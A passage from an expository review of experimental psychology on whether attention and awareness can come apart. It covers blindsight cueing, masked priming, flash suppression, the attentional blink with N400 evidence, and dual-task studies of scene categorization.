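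Shanks applied this to a well-known experiment by Sklar and colleagues, who used continuous flash suppression to hide sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =". They then tested whether participants read a digit aloud faster when it was the correct answer. On the awareness test, 34 of 42 participants scored above chance. After the researchers excluded 25 people, the remaining 17 showed about 15 milliseconds of priming, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 23.4. Shanks's formula, converted into milliseconds, predicts about 7 from regression alone, which is just inside the interval.

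The reanalysis shows that the experiment could have produced its main result without any unconscious arithmetic. It does not show that unconscious arithmetic is impossible. The selected participants had slightly more priming than the whole group, whereas regression predicts slightly less, though the difference was not significant.

It is better to select participants using one half of the awareness test, such as the odd trials, and check their awareness with the other half. Shanks reanalysed a visual search experiment in which 14 of 40 participants scored at or below chance on the first half of the awareness test. On the second half, nine of the 14 improved and two got worse, and as a group they were no longer at chance. It is a warning sign when a paper uses the same awareness score both to select "unaware" participants and to show that they were unaware.

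Selecting *trials* raises a similar problem, because some trials on which people saw the stimulus will be misclassified as "unseen". Schmidt and colleagues think there is a worse fault. In one of their experiments, people judged whether a hidden shape was a square or a diamond and rated its visibility. They were still right on 59% of the trials with the lowest rating, "no experience", compared with 68.8% of all trials (a d′ of about 0.98).

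According to signal detection theory, evidence in such a task runs from "clearly a square" to "clearly a diamond", and people give the lowest ratings when it falls near the middle. This will happen on some trials even if the shapes are fairly easy to tell apart. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that low ratings show that people were undecided on those trials, not that the shapes were impossible to tell apart.

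Their argument works against calling a stimulus invisible because of a selected set of trials. It is less decisive against the narrower claim that a person had no experience on those trials, because experience might vary from trial to trial while the stimulus stays the same. But the narrower claim depends on trusting each rating, which raises the criterion problem again.

### When to ask

Stockart and colleagues recommend collecting every measure on the same trial where possible, and 94% of the group agreed. Awareness fluctuates, so a test in a separate session cannot show on which trials of the main experiment people saw the stimulus. People may also attend more closely to the hidden stimulus once the experimenter asks about it. This is a serious problem in a study of attention, because the awareness test may change the attention the experimenter is trying to control.

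Combining all the tasks in each trial can also change the effect being measured. Schmidt and colleagues compared separate tasks with a triple task, in which participants responded to the visible shape, judged the hidden one and rated its visibility on every trial. Responses to the visible shape were 160 milliseconds slower in the triple task. As the delay between the hidden shape and its mask increased, priming grew in the separate task but shrank in the triple task. The triple task always came last, so practice may explain part of the difference, though practice seems unlikely to have slowed responses.

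Schmidt and colleagues prefer experiments in which a single change increases priming while reducing awareness, as a longer delay does with some masks. Opposite trends are hard to explain if priming simply follows awareness, and the experimenter does not have to prove that awareness was ever zero or discard any participant's data. Stockart and colleagues reply that some single-process models can also produce opposite trends, and that researchers have so far found these trends mainly with simple stimuli, such as shapes and colours.

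## Test whether attention works on something unseen

Experimenters look for attention without awareness in two ways. They can hide a stimulus and check whether it draws attention. They can also direct attention with an instruction, a visible cue or a demanding task, and check whether this changes how people process a stimulus they do not see.

In the first design, the experimenter compares responses to a visible target that appears where the hidden stimulus was with responses to the same target elsewhere. Participants must be unable to tell where the hidden stimulus was, because otherwise they might have chosen to attend there. In the second design, the experimenter must measure an indirect sign of processing, such as priming, with and without attention. The experimenter must also test awareness in the *attended* condition, because attention often makes faint things easier to see, and a digit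 that people miss while distracted may be visible when they attend.

The second design tests more directly whether attention is sufficient for awareness. A hidden picture can draw someone's attention to the left side of a screen without her attending to the picture itself.

### Cueing a patient with blindsight

The best-known evidence comes from one man, GY, who has blindsight because a road accident damaged his primary visual cortex. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1999), in *Attention without awareness in blindsight*, gave him cues that signalled where a target was likely to appear in his blind field. Like people with normal vision, he responded faster to targets in the cued place than elsewhere, but he consistently denied seeing the targets.

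Some of the cues were symbols in the part of the visual field where GY can see. Others appeared in his blind field, and these worked even when they indicated a place some distance away. A flash might briefly make the visual system more responsive to anything nearby, but this would not help with a distant target, so GY must have used what the cue indicated. Some of the blind-field cues gave him a "non-visual awareness", a feeling that something had happened without any visual appearance, but the cues worked whether or not he had this feeling.

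GY might have detected targets faster only because he was readier to press the key when he expected one. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004), in *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, therefore asked him to judge a target's orientation. He was faster when a cue had signalled the target's location, and no less accurate, so he was not trading accuracy for speed.

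It is less certain that GY saw nothing, because patients' blind fields may not be completely blind. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) describes eight patients, all of whom reported seeing or sensing something in the blind field at least occasionally. Four did so on more than 10% of trials, with comments such as "barely could see images". *Blindsight and shape perception* reports that shapes in the sighted field could help patients consciously perceive shapes that continued into the blind field, and concludes that the loss of conscious vision is "far from total". Scattered light does not explain blindsight in general, because patients cannot detect a spot of light that falls on the optic disc, where the eye has no receptors, but can detect the same spot in the blind field around it.

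These findings mean that we cannot assume GY was unaware of a target just because it fell in his blind field, though they do not show that he saw the targets he denied seeing. His report on each trial is better evidence, but he may be cautious about calling a faint impression "seeing". The cueing results therefore show that attention helps GY respond to targets he says he does not see, but not that he had no experience of them.

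Evidence from other patients is scarce. *Neural Correlates of Visuospatial Attention to Unseen Stimuli in Hemianopic Patients* could cite only a few earlier studies. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* reports that cues also help monkeys with damage to primary visual cortex. The benefit is therefore probably not unique to GY, although monkeys cannot describe what they see.

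### Hidden digits and discs

Experiments on people with normal vision avoid the problem of relying on one patient. In the hidden-digit experiments that Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene published in 2002, priming depended on whether participants could anticipate when the two digits would appear. When they focused on a different moment, the priming disappeared, whether the hidden digit was identical to the visible one or only on the same side of 5. Many psychologists had thought masked priming was automatic. Attending at the right moment was necessary for the priming but did not make the hidden digit visible. *Hide and Seek* cites later experiments to support the general claim that unseen stimuli need top-down attention to produce priming or cueing.

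In 2008 Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood extended the argument from blindsight to normal vision. They showed participants pairs of coloured discs, each made invisible by a coloured ring that followed it. Participants judged a ring's colour faster when the hidden disc matched it and slower when the disc was a different colour. The size of this effect depended on where they were attending, yet they did not see the discs even at the attended place.

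Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, hid numbers with continuous flash suppression and found that spatial cueing neither increased nor decreased priming. They were testing a hypothesis that runs against Naccache's result, that withdrawing attention weakens the suppression and lets people process more of a hidden number's meaning. The experiment is not a clean failure to replicate Naccache because it used a different method of hiding the numbers and a different kind of attention. If flash suppression prevents numbers from producing any priming, there would be no priming for attention to change.

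### Load and features

Bahrami, Lavie and Rees tested in 2007 whether attention can reach hidden stimuli that are irrelevant to a person's task. Participants in a brain scanner did an easy or a difficult task at the centre of gaze while flash suppression hid other images off to the side. Primary visual cortex responded more strongly to the hidden images during the easy task. According to Lavie's load theory, people cannot hold spare capacity in reserve, so attention that an easy task doesn't use spills over to other things. In this experiment it seems to have spilled over to images that participants did not see.

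Attention can alter activity in visual areas even when no stimulus is there, so a change in brain activity does not always reflect a change in the processing of the hidden stimulus. Smout and Mattingley dealt with this problem by embedding a hidden signal in every second image of a flickering stream of visual noise, so that the signal produced an electrical brain response at its own frequency. In 23 people, attending to the stream increased the response at that frequency.

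Attention to a feature can affect hidden stimuli too. Kanai, Tsuchiya and Verstraten, in *The scope and limits of top-down attention in unconscious visual processing*, hid tilted gratings and measured their aftereffects, which make later gratings look tilted slightly the other way. Attention to a feature changed the aftereffect even when participants had not seen the grating, while attention to the grating's location changed it only when they had.

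This last result conflicts with the experiment on coloured discs, and recent work has not resolved the conflict. Yang and Liao (2026), in *Pupillary responses to invisible brightness escape from attentional modulation*, measured the pupil, which narrows in response to light. It was slightly smaller after hidden bright patches than after hidden dark ones, so the visual system must have processed some information about their brightness. In a first experiment with 17 people, attending to brightness instead of orientation did not change this response. It did not change the response to visible patches either, so the result is weak evidence about hidden patches in particular.

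The second experiment is more informative. Twelve people watched for a letter in a stream that appeared on either a bright or a dark patch. Their pupils were larger when the stream was on the dark patch, but only if they could see the patches. When the patches were hidden, a trial-by-trial analysis favoured "no effect of attention" by about 18 to 1, but a comparison of the participants' averages did so by only about 3 to 1.

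The method used to hide the stimuli may explain part of this disagreement. Kanai, Yang and Handschack all used interocular suppression and found that spatial attention had no effect on hidden stimuli, whereas the study with coloured discs used masking. If interocular suppression blocks more of the signal at an early stage, attention may have less signal to act on. But Bahrami and colleagues also used interocular suppression and did find an effect of attention, so the method cannot be the whole explanation.

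### Hidden pictures that draw attention

Jiang, Costello and colleagues (2006), in *A gender- and sexual orientation-dependent spatial attentional effect of invisible images*, used the other design. They hid a picture of a nude on one side and a scrambled picture on the other for 800 milliseconds, using flash suppression. Participants then judged which way a small striped patch on one side was tilted. If the nude had drawn their attention, they should have done better when the patch appeared on the same side as the nude. There were four groups of ten participants. Scientific American reports that they could press a separate key if they noticed anything unusual.

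Hidden pictures of naked women attracted the attention of heterosexual men, and hidden pictures of naked men attracted that of heterosexual women. Gay men's results resembled those of heterosexual women. Some pictures repelled attention, since heterosexual men did worse on the side where a picture of a naked man was hidden. Brightness or contrast can't easily explain these effects, because the same pictures affected the groups differently.

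Chen, Scott and Dienes (2023) registered the design and analysis of a replication in advance. Their report, *Is conscious perception necessary to direct attention?*, found "moderate" evidence that hidden nudes of the opposite sex attract the attention of heterosexual people. By convention, this means that the data were roughly three to ten times more likely if the effect exists than if it does not. But the replication supports the effect only for pictures that participants *said* they had not seen, so it is open to the criterion problem. The original study made the stronger claim that participants could not locate the pictures even when they had to choose a side.

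Surya Gayet, a reviewer of the planned replication, pointed out that a significant effect on attention and a non-significant awareness score do not show that the first is larger than the second (review in Reeder, 2023, *Can sexually salient stimuli direct attention outside of conscious awareness?*). Researchers need to compare the two directly, in standardised units.

It is also unclear how strongly visible nudes attract attention. Novák, Bártová and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Bias and Recognition of Sexual Images*, showed 113 people erotic and neutral pictures and found no reliable shift of attention towards the erotic ones, though people remembered those much better. Perhaps people can ignore such pictures only when they see them. But a small or unreliable effect with visible pictures is a reason to be cautious about the effect of unseen ones, which first appeared in groups of ten.

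Other experiments on hidden stimuli give mixed results. In *Emotional faces guide the eyes in the absence of awareness*, people's gaze moved towards hidden fearful faces and away from hidden angry ones. Hidden coloured cues have also captured attention when they matched what participants were looking for. But flicker too fast to see did not draw attention, though visible flicker did. In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, 27 people did a memory task with hidden stimuli and showed no selective shift of attention.

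### A cue to one eye

Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026) report a different kind of unconscious cueing in *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access*. Participants looked through a mirror stereoscope, which sends a separate image to each eye. They saw a white square and then a letter H in the centre of the view, and pressed a key when the letter appeared. The square and the letter went either to the same eye or to different eyes. People usually cannot tell which eye has received an image. When the letter came 100 milliseconds after the square, participants responded faster if both had gone to the same eye. The advantage was 10, 13 and 7 milliseconds in three experiments, with 16, 12 and 20 participants respectively. There was no reliable advantage at shorter or longer intervals.

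Participants saw both the square and the letter. The only property they could not report was which eye received each one. Even if Fuentes and Valle-Inclán are right that the cue directed attention, they have shown only that an unreported property of a visible stimulus can guide attention, not that people can attend to a stimulus they do not see.

Gayet (2026) offers a simpler explanation of the advantage in *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*. A flash to one eye briefly makes that eye dominant, which strengthens everything it receives next. This effect typically peaks after about 85 to 100 milliseconds and is nearly gone after 200 to 300, which fits the timing of the advantage.

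In the third experiment, the square sometimes went to both eyes. Participants were no slower when the letter went to the uncued eye than when the cue had gone to both eyes. Fuentes and Valle-Inclán argue that a shift in dominance should have made them slower. Gayet replies that an attentional explanation also predicts slower responses, and that the comparison is unfair because a cue to both eyes delivers twice the stimulation. Self and Roelfsema (2010), in *A monocular, unconscious form of visual attention*, had earlier argued that local sensory interactions do not explain such effects. But they found their one-eye effect at 50 milliseconds, an interval at which Fuentes and Valle-Inclán found no reliable effect.

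The awareness test is weak as well. On 60 trials, participants tried to tell which eye had received the letter. Fuentes and Valle-Inclán would have excluded anyone who was right more than 55% of the time, but nobody was. This is odd, because if all 48 people had been guessing, about nine should have scored above 55% by luck. The test also took place before the main task, so it didn't measure awareness during the task itself.

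Gayet requires anyone who claims unconscious attention to show that the benefit comes from attentional selection, not from an earlier change in the senses, and that the relevant information is unavailable to awareness. The distant cues shown to GY provide good evidence for the first point but weaker evidence for the second, and the cue to one eye establishes neither.

### Attending to a place or to an object

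Mole objected that people in such experiments attend to a place but fail to see the object there. The table shows how he could extend the objection. In each experiment, participants may have been attending to something other than the hidden item.

| Experiment | What participants did not see or could not report | What they may have attended to instead |
|---|---|---|
| Kentridge and colleagues, GY | The target | The cued place |
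| Naccache and colleagues | The first digit | The moment when digits were due |
| Kentridge and colleagues, coloured discs | The disc | The place, or the visible ring |
| Kanai and colleagues | The grating | A feature that the grating shared |
| Jiang and colleagues | The nude | One side of the screen |
| Fuentes and Valle-Inclán | The eye that received the cue | The visible square and letter |

In 2013 Norman, Heywood and Kentridge tried to meet this objection by testing for attention to an unseen *object*. In a standard test with visible objects, two rectangles lie side by side, and a cue appears at one end of one of them. People respond faster to a target at the other end of the same rectangle than to a target equally far from the cue in the other rectangle. Distance cannot explain the difference, so psychologists usually conclude that people attend to the whole cued rectangle.

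Norman and colleagues used continuous masking to hide the objects but left the cue and target visible. Participants still responded faster when both fell within the same object. They reported no awareness of the objects and could not detect them in a separate signal-detection test. Chou and Yeh had found a similar advantage a year earlier using flash suppression.

Mole could reply that participants attended only to the visible cue and target, and that the hidden edges affected how their attention spread from one to the other. But this explanation could also apply to visible rectangles, where most psychologists accept the advantage as a sign of attention to the object. To treat the two cases differently, he needs a reason other than that people do not see the hidden object. Otherwise he is assuming that attention requires awareness, which is the point in dispute. He could consistently reject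 the standard test in both cases, but then he would need another account of what it is to attend to an object.

### How much survives

The evidence indicates that attention can change how people process a stimulus they deny seeing and, in several experiments, cannot detect or identify. This evidence includes experiments with masked digits, discs and objects, and brain responses to hidden images, so it does not depend on the results from the patient GY or from nude images. It is less clear which kinds of attention have this effect, because spatial attention affected the processing of hidden stimuli in some experiments and not in others. It is also less clear whether people attend to the hidden stimulus itself, though the experiments on hidden objects are the best evidence that they do.

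If attention is whatever cueing experiments measure, these results show that attention is not sufficient for awareness. Someone who rejects that conclusion must argue either that participants faintly saw every stimulus or that they attended to none of them. Marchetti argues a version of the second. According to Tsuchiya and van Boxtel's summary of his view, attention always comes with some kind of conscious perception. A person who attends to an empty-looking place is at least conscious of the place, so Marchetti can accept most of the results without giving up his view.

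Most critics of double dissociation do not need such a defence, because their theories predict that attention will sometimes fail to produce awareness. Dehaene's theory, for example, predicts that people will not see a digit that is too weak, even if they attend to it.

*The attention schema theory* proposes that awareness is a simplified model that the brain keeps of its own attention. On this view, people can attend to something without being aware of it if the model fails to register it, but they should then control their attention less well. Its proponents reject, or at least doubt, the other half of the double dissociation, awareness without attention, which no experiment with unseen stimuli can establish.

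## Test what becomes of items missed in the attentional blink

Masks and flash suppression weaken a stimulus, which may limit the effect attention can have on it. The attentional blink largely avoids this problem. In the blink, people fail to report a word or picture they would normally see because they found another target a few hundred milliseconds earlier. The same item, with the same items around it, can be missed on one trial and reported on another, so the difference must come from what the brain was doing when the item arrived.

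### One trial of a rapid stream

In the 1992 experiment that gave the effect its name, Jane Raymond, Kimron Shapiro and Karen Arnell showed letters one at a time in the same place, at about eleven per second. All were black except for one white letter, the first target. When the stream ended, participants named the white letter and said whether an X, the second target, had appeared after it. The *lag* is the number of steps from the first target to the second. An X at lag 1 appeared about 90 milliseconds after the white letter, and an X at lag 3 appeared about 270 milliseconds after it.

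Researchers score the second answer only on trials where the first was correct. A participant who missed the white letter may have had nothing to distract her from the X, so including her answer would hide how much finding the first target impairs detection of the second.

People usually detect the second target when it comes immediately after the first (lag 1), which researchers call "lag-1 sparing". They do much worse when it comes about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, and recover at longer lags. This dip disappeared when participants could ignore the first target, the white letter, so the letters surrounding the second target, the X, do not explain it.

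A common explanation divides visual processing into two stages. In the first, the brain analyses every item, but the results last only a moment. In the second, it stores items in working memory so that the person can report them, but it can process very little at a time. A second target that arrives while the brain is still storing the first has to wait, and the next item in the stream may overwrite it. A target at lag 1 may avoid this by entering the second stage together with the first target.

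However, sparing can extend to several targets in a row if no distractor interrupts them, which is hard to explain if a single target fills the second stage. Some theorists therefore attribute the blink to the distractor that follows the first target. They propose that it disrupts the setting that lets targets in, or makes the brain suppress what comes next.

*Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* reports a test of whether people miss a target that soon follows another because they become more cautious about reporting it. Twenty-four people watched striped patterns at a rate of ten per second and said whether the second target was tilted clockwise, tilted anticlockwise or absent, as it was on a third of trials. When the targets were 100 or 300 milliseconds apart, people were 8.9 percentage points less accurate at detecting the second than when the gap was 700 or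 900 milliseconds, and 13.5 points less accurate at judging its tilt. They also gave more false alarms, whereas greater caution would have produced fewer. In a signal detection analysis, the blink reduced sensitivity but did not change the criterion for reporting a target.

### What the N400 reveals about missed words

About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative wave called the N400, which is larger when the word does not fit its context. Luck, Vogel and Shapiro (1996) used it in *Word meanings can be accessed but not reported during the attentional blink* to test how far the brain processes a word that people miss.

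In a version that the same three researchers published in 1998, each trial began with a context word, such as SHOE. A rapid stream of blue letter strings followed, containing a row of identical digits and then a red word. Participants reported whether the digit was odd or even, and whether the red word was related to the context word (SOCK) or unrelated (DESK). The researchers then subtracted the brain's response to related words from its response to unrelated ones, which removes whatever the two kinds of trial have in common, including the response to the stream. A difference can remain only if the brain has processed the red word's meaning far enough to register whether it is related to the context word.

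Participants were much less accurate at lag 3 than at lag 1 or lag 8, but the N400 was just as large. This suggests that the brain processed the meaning of words that participants could not judge correctly. If missed words produced no N400, the average N400 should have been much smaller at lag 3. Suppose that accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, about as large a drop as in the 1998 experiment. Participants choose between two answers, so if they guess whenever they miss the word, they will be right on half of those trials. They would therefore have identified the word on 80% of trials when accuracy was 90%, but on only 30% when it was 65%, and the average N400 would shrink to less than two-fifths of its usual size.

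"Undiminished" here means no smaller inside the blink than outside it. *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink* points out that the 1998 experiment also found a smaller N400 when participants had to report both targets than when they reported only the second. This reduction was the same at every lag, so it does not explain the blink, but it does mean that the first task affected how the brain processed the word.

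Priming experiments give similar results without brain recordings. In 1997 Shapiro and colleagues had people report three target words from a stream. Participants reported the third word more accurately when it was related in meaning to the second, even if they had missed the second. Missed letters also made it easier to detect the same letter in the other case (upper or lower), so the effect did not depend only on shape. *Priming the Semantic Neighbourhood during the Attentional Blink* (Harris and Little, 2010) cites several other studies in which missed targets primed related items. The early priming experiments are evidence that some meaning survives the blink, but they did not compare missed words with reported ones, so they do not show how much the blink removes.

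Other brain responses help to show at what stage the missed item is lost. In 1998, Vogel, Luck and Shapiro found that the P1, a response from visual cortex about 80 to 100 milliseconds after a stimulus, was the same size inside and outside the blink. The P3, a later wave that many researchers associate with storing information in working memory, was much smaller or absent during the blink. In 2005, Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene used a simpler design with only two targets, each followed by a mask. They again found that early responses remained during the blink, while the P3 depended on whether people saw the second target. Dehaene's global workspace theory predicts this result, but it would also occur if the P3 reflected storing an item for later report rather than experiencing it.

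### When the N400 disappears too

Later experiments have often found the N400 reduced or absent during the blink. Giesbrecht, Sy and Elliott (2007), in *Electrophysiological Evidence for Both Perceptual and Postperceptual Selection during the Attentional Blink*, varied the difficulty of the first task by changing how much participants had to process. The N400 persisted during the blink when the first task was easy, as in the 1998 experiment, but disappeared when it was hard.

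In 2010, Laura Batterink and colleagues used almost the same method as the 1998 experiment, but separated trials with correct answers from trials with incorrect ones. They found a clear N400 when participants judged the second word correctly and none when they got it wrong. Two other groups used the second word as a prime for a later word, and found that it affected the N400 to the later word only if people could report it. Bettina Rolke and colleagues had found in 2001 that missed words did affect the N400 to a later word, and that the difference between missed and recognised words was not quite significant. But their graphs show an N400 about three times as large for recognised words, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm the difference.

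Guida, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*, repeated the test with photographs. People recognise scenes constantly, so if the brain can extract any meaning automatically, scenes are a good candidate. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, who saw ten pictures per second. In the first experiment, participants saw a picture such as a doghouse in a yard, and later judged whether the second target was related to it (a dog in a kitchen) or not (a mug on a table). They were right on 62% of trials at lag 2 and 83% at lag 8, counting trials where they said they had guessed as wrong.

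The N400 was smaller at lag 2 than at lag 8. When participants answered correctly at lag 2, it was present but came about 150 milliseconds late, as expected if the picture's access to a later stage was delayed. When they answered incorrectly, it was absent. The second experiment used the missed picture as a prime for a clearly visible one, and the third tested whether a missed picture primed a repetition of itself that differed only in colour. In both, the N400 was again absent on incorrect trials.

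The evidence that missed pictures produced no N400 is modest. Across the three experiments, the data were about 3.4 to 4.2 times more likely if the N400 was absent than under the alternative that Guida and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that the brain might extract a picture's meaning without passing it on to the processes that generate the N400.

Sorting trials by accuracy could also hide a response to missed pictures. In the first experiment, the participant's answer and her N400 both depend on how closely related the two pictures seem to her. If she sees the second picture but misjudges the relation, her answer will be wrong and her N400 may be reversed. Averaging these trials with those on which she missed the picture could cancel out a response to the missed ones. The third experiment is less open to this problem because participants only had to say whether two pictures were the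 same. In all three experiments, the N400 was smaller at the short lag even when Guida and colleagues averaged correct and incorrect trials together. This result doesn't depend on sorting, and it directly conflicts with the 1998 finding for words.

### Why the results conflict

The difference between words and pictures cannot explain the conflict, since experiments with words have also produced conflicting results. Giesbrecht's result suggests that the outcome depends on the first task. This fits Lavie's load theory, since an easy first task might leave enough capacity to process the second target's meaning but not enough to report it.

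Guida and colleagues doubt that the difficulty of the first task explains all the findings. A harder first task should also produce a larger blink, but the blink was larger in the 1998 experiment, where the N400 survived, than in Batterink's, where it did not. Accuracy fell by about 25 points in the first and about 10 in the second. A follow-up to Giesbrecht's experiment found no effect of difficulty on the N400, but the harder task did not enlarge the blink either, so it may not have been much harder.

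Task switching might also explain why experiments disagree about missed words, because judging a digit and then a word's meaning requires two different kinds of decision. François Vachon and Pierre Jolicœur found that the N400 was delayed and reduced when people had to switch tasks at short lags, but not when they did the same task throughout. However, the experiments that disagree all required a switch.

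A 2022 review by Alon Zivony and Dominique Lamy concludes that most studies find a smaller N400 during the blink. The original result may still be correct for the words and tasks tested, and Giesbrecht's easy condition reproduced it. But missed words do not always receive full semantic processing during the blink. Citing a missed word as an example of deep processing without awareness therefore requires evidence from the same experiment that its meaning was processed.

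### Is the loss all-or-none?

If people sometimes see the second target dimly but report it as missed, an N400 to missed words might reflect a faint experience of them. In 2004, Sergent and Dehaene asked participants to rate the second target's visibility on a continuous scale. During the blink, ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale, with few in between. Sergent and Dehaene concluded that an item either reaches awareness or does not, as global workspace theory would predict.

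In 2023 Michael Cohen, Jonathan Keefe and Timothy Brady used behavioural evidence to argue that awareness instead varies by degrees. They asked people to reproduce a property of what they had seen on a continuous scale, rather than choose between a few answers, and found no evidence of all-or-none failures.

One result from the experiment with tilted patterns fits a graded loss. At short lags, participants more often got the second target's tilt wrong despite detecting it. Some of these answers were probably guesses, since false alarms also rose. When Guida and colleagues tested the priming of repeated pictures, the N400 was larger at lag 8 than at lag 2, even for pictures that participants had matched correctly. The researchers suggest that pictures reported during the blink were less clear or less complete, which would also fit a graded loss.

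The two sides may be describing different things. Sid Kouider and colleagues proposed that access to awareness can be all-or-none while the content that enters awareness varies in completeness. A participant might be fully aware of a few fragments of a face and unaware of the rest, and then give the face a middling rating. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods cannot distinguish all-or-none awareness of graded content from graded awareness. This limitation applies both to Sergent and Dehaene's ratings and to the evidence against them.

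The answer may also vary with the task. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* reports that people's awareness of a scene's gist was more graded when their main task was more demanding. This is evidence against the claim that awareness is always all-or-none, though the paper does not present it as a decisive test.

### Seen and then forgotten

In the experiments by Luck and colleagues, participants answered one or two seconds after the word disappeared. They might have experienced the word briefly but lost it before storing it. If so, the blink would be a failure of memory, and an N400 to an unreported word would not be evidence of unconscious processing.

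In 1975 Mary Potter showed people eight pictures per second. They detected about 70% of the targets when she told them beforehand what to look for ("a boat"), but remembered about 10% when she named the target only after the stream. They seem to have understood many pictures briefly and then forgotten them. Items missed in the attentional blink might be forgotten in the same way, but the comparison is imperfect because participants in blink experiments know what kind of target to expect and still miss it. The advance description in Potter's experiment may also have helped the visual system pick out pictures that would otherwise never have reached awareness.

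Asking participants how visible a target was, as well as what it was, can help. *The Experiential Blink* compares these two measures for the second target and finds that, at very short lags, participants often identified it correctly but rated it as poorly visible. Lag-1 sparing may therefore preserve the ability to report a target more than the experience of it. This supports the idea that storing something in working memory and consciously perceiving it may be different processes. But the forgetting hypothesis requires the opposite pattern, in which people experience the target but cannot report it later.

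Visibility ratings also come after the stream, so a participant who has forgotten an item will rate it as unseen. The blink alone cannot rule out a very brief experience. The disappearance of the P3 cannot rule it out either, because under both hypotheses the item never got into working memory.

### When distraction helps

In 2005 Christian Olivers and Sander Nieuwenhuis found that people reported the second target more often when they listened to music or thought about something unrelated during the task. If the first target used up a limited supply of attention, anything else that drew on that supply should have made the blink worse. They suggested that people normally give the stream too much attention, so they process distractors as well as targets, and the distractors interfere. Music or unrelated thoughts would then help by reducing the attention people give to the stream.

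Koch and Tsuchiya cite the finding as a case in which attention and awareness have opposite effects, since people who attend less to the stream see more of what is in it. But although the distraction reduces attention to the stream as a whole, it may draw mostly on attention to the first target and the distractors, leaving more for the second target. To show opposite effects on a single item, an experimenter would have to measure attention to the second target separately and find that it fell while reports of that target improved. The finding is stronger evidence against explaining the blink by a simple shortage of resources, and the sparing of several consecutive targets also counts against that explanation.

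### Did the missed item receive attention?

Every item in a standard stream appears at the same place, where participants are looking for a target. A missed word is therefore at an attended place, and it often has the property they are searching for, such as being red. Guida and colleagues note that words at unattended places produce a strongly reduced N400. If a missed word in the blink still produces a full N400, spatial attention probably helped the brain process it. If attention is defined by place or features, this would be attention without awareness.

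If "attention" refers only to the later stage, a missed item receives neither attention nor awareness. This reading is legitimate if researchers can identify that stage by something other than report. Mei-Ching Lien and colleagues showed one way to do this by having participants respond to a tone with a foot pedal and then judge a word by hand. When the word closely followed the tone, the judgement was delayed and the N400 was later and smaller, even though the two tasks used different senses and limbs. Researchers can use this interference to detect a limit shared by the two tasks without relying on whether anyone failed to see the word.

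Zivony and Eimer (2021) give a reason to resist both readings. They treat attentional selection as a process that unfolds over time, not as a single operation or stage. On this account, the brain could begin to select the second target but not finish before the next item arrives. The target would then be neither fully attended nor fully unattended. Experimenters can still measure how far selection got, and if it got further for a missed target than for a distractor, that would be evidence of *some* attention without awareness.

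It is also uncertain whether attention to the first target causes the blink. Alef Ophir, Sherman and Lamy (2018), in *An attentional blink in the absence of spatial attention*, report that a blink can follow an event that people had not spatially attended to. Lamy (2017), in *Consciousness at a Price*, makes the stronger claim that conscious perception of the first event is both necessary and sufficient for the blink, while spatial attention to it is neither. If she is right, the blink results from becoming aware of the first event, and it would be a mistake to treat the blink as a simple way of withdrawing attention from the second target. The first event might still occupy some non-spatial form of attention, however.

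## Occupy attention with a second task and test what is still seen

To show that people can be aware of something without attending to it, an experimenter has to draw their attention away from it and find that they still see it. Experimenters usually do this with a dual task, comparing how well people judge a stimulus with and without a demanding main task. Koch and Tsuchiya's example of people spotting animals while busy with something else comes from such an experiment.

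### Letters at the centre, a picture at the side

In *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention*, Li, VanRullen and colleagues (2002) kept participants busy with a cluster of five letters at the centre of gaze. The letters were randomly rotated Ts and Ls, and participants had to say whether all five were the same or one was different. After 133 to 240 milliseconds, depending on the participant, an F replaced and masked each letter.

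A colour photograph flashed for 27 milliseconds, starting 53 milliseconds after the letters appeared. Its location was unpredictable, but always about six degrees from the centre, a little over half the width of a fist at arm's length. A mask followed the photograph too. Participants held down a mouse button and released it as fast as they could if the photograph contained an animal. They then answered the question about the letters.

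Only five people took part in the main experiment, and two of them had co-written the paper. The researchers dropped another participant because he could not keep his attention on the letters. Training usually took more than ten hours and about 12,000 trials per person. The researchers shortened the letter display each time someone scored above 85% on the letters in a block of trials. They continued this until performance was stable and the display lasted less than 250 milliseconds.

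Participants were right about the letters 77% of the time when they did only that task. None of the five was significantly less accurate on either task when doing both. The researchers then replaced the photograph with a single T or L, or with a disc that was red on one side and green on the other, and got very different results.

| Judgement at the side | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the letter task |
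|---|---|---|
| Does the photograph contain an animal? | 76% | No significant drop |
| Is the letter a T or an L? | 74% | 51% |
| Is red on the left or the right of the disc? | 78% | 51% |

Chance is 50%, so the letter task left participants guessing about the single letter and the disc. This is surprising because a photograph of an animal is far more complex than a two-coloured disc.

Participants cannot have regularly attended to the photograph first and then switched to the letters. The photograph disappeared 80 milliseconds after the letters came on, so switching would have left them at least that much less time for the letters. When Li and colleagues shortened the letter display by 66 milliseconds in a control experiment, accuracy on the letters fell from 77% to 66%, but there was no such fall in the dual task. Occasional switching would not explain the result either. If a photograph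 needed full attention and a participant attended to it on one trial in ten, she would be right about the photograph on 76% of those trials and 50% of the others, or only about 53% overall.

Participants did take longer to respond to the photographs in the dual task, 608 milliseconds instead of 491. Li and colleagues think this delay probably arose when participants had to choose and make two responses. They add that attention speeds up perception, which could also explain the delay. If it explains even part of the delay, then diverting attention slowed participants' perception of the photographs, although it did not noticeably affect their accuracy.

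Training may also have affected the result. The test photographs were new to the participants, and the same amount of practice did not help them with the discs, so they had not simply memorised pictures or learned to do any two tasks at once. Li and colleagues also cite a compatible result from untrained people. Still, ten hours of practice may have taught participants to spare a little attention for the side of the screen, which may have been enough for animals but not for discs.

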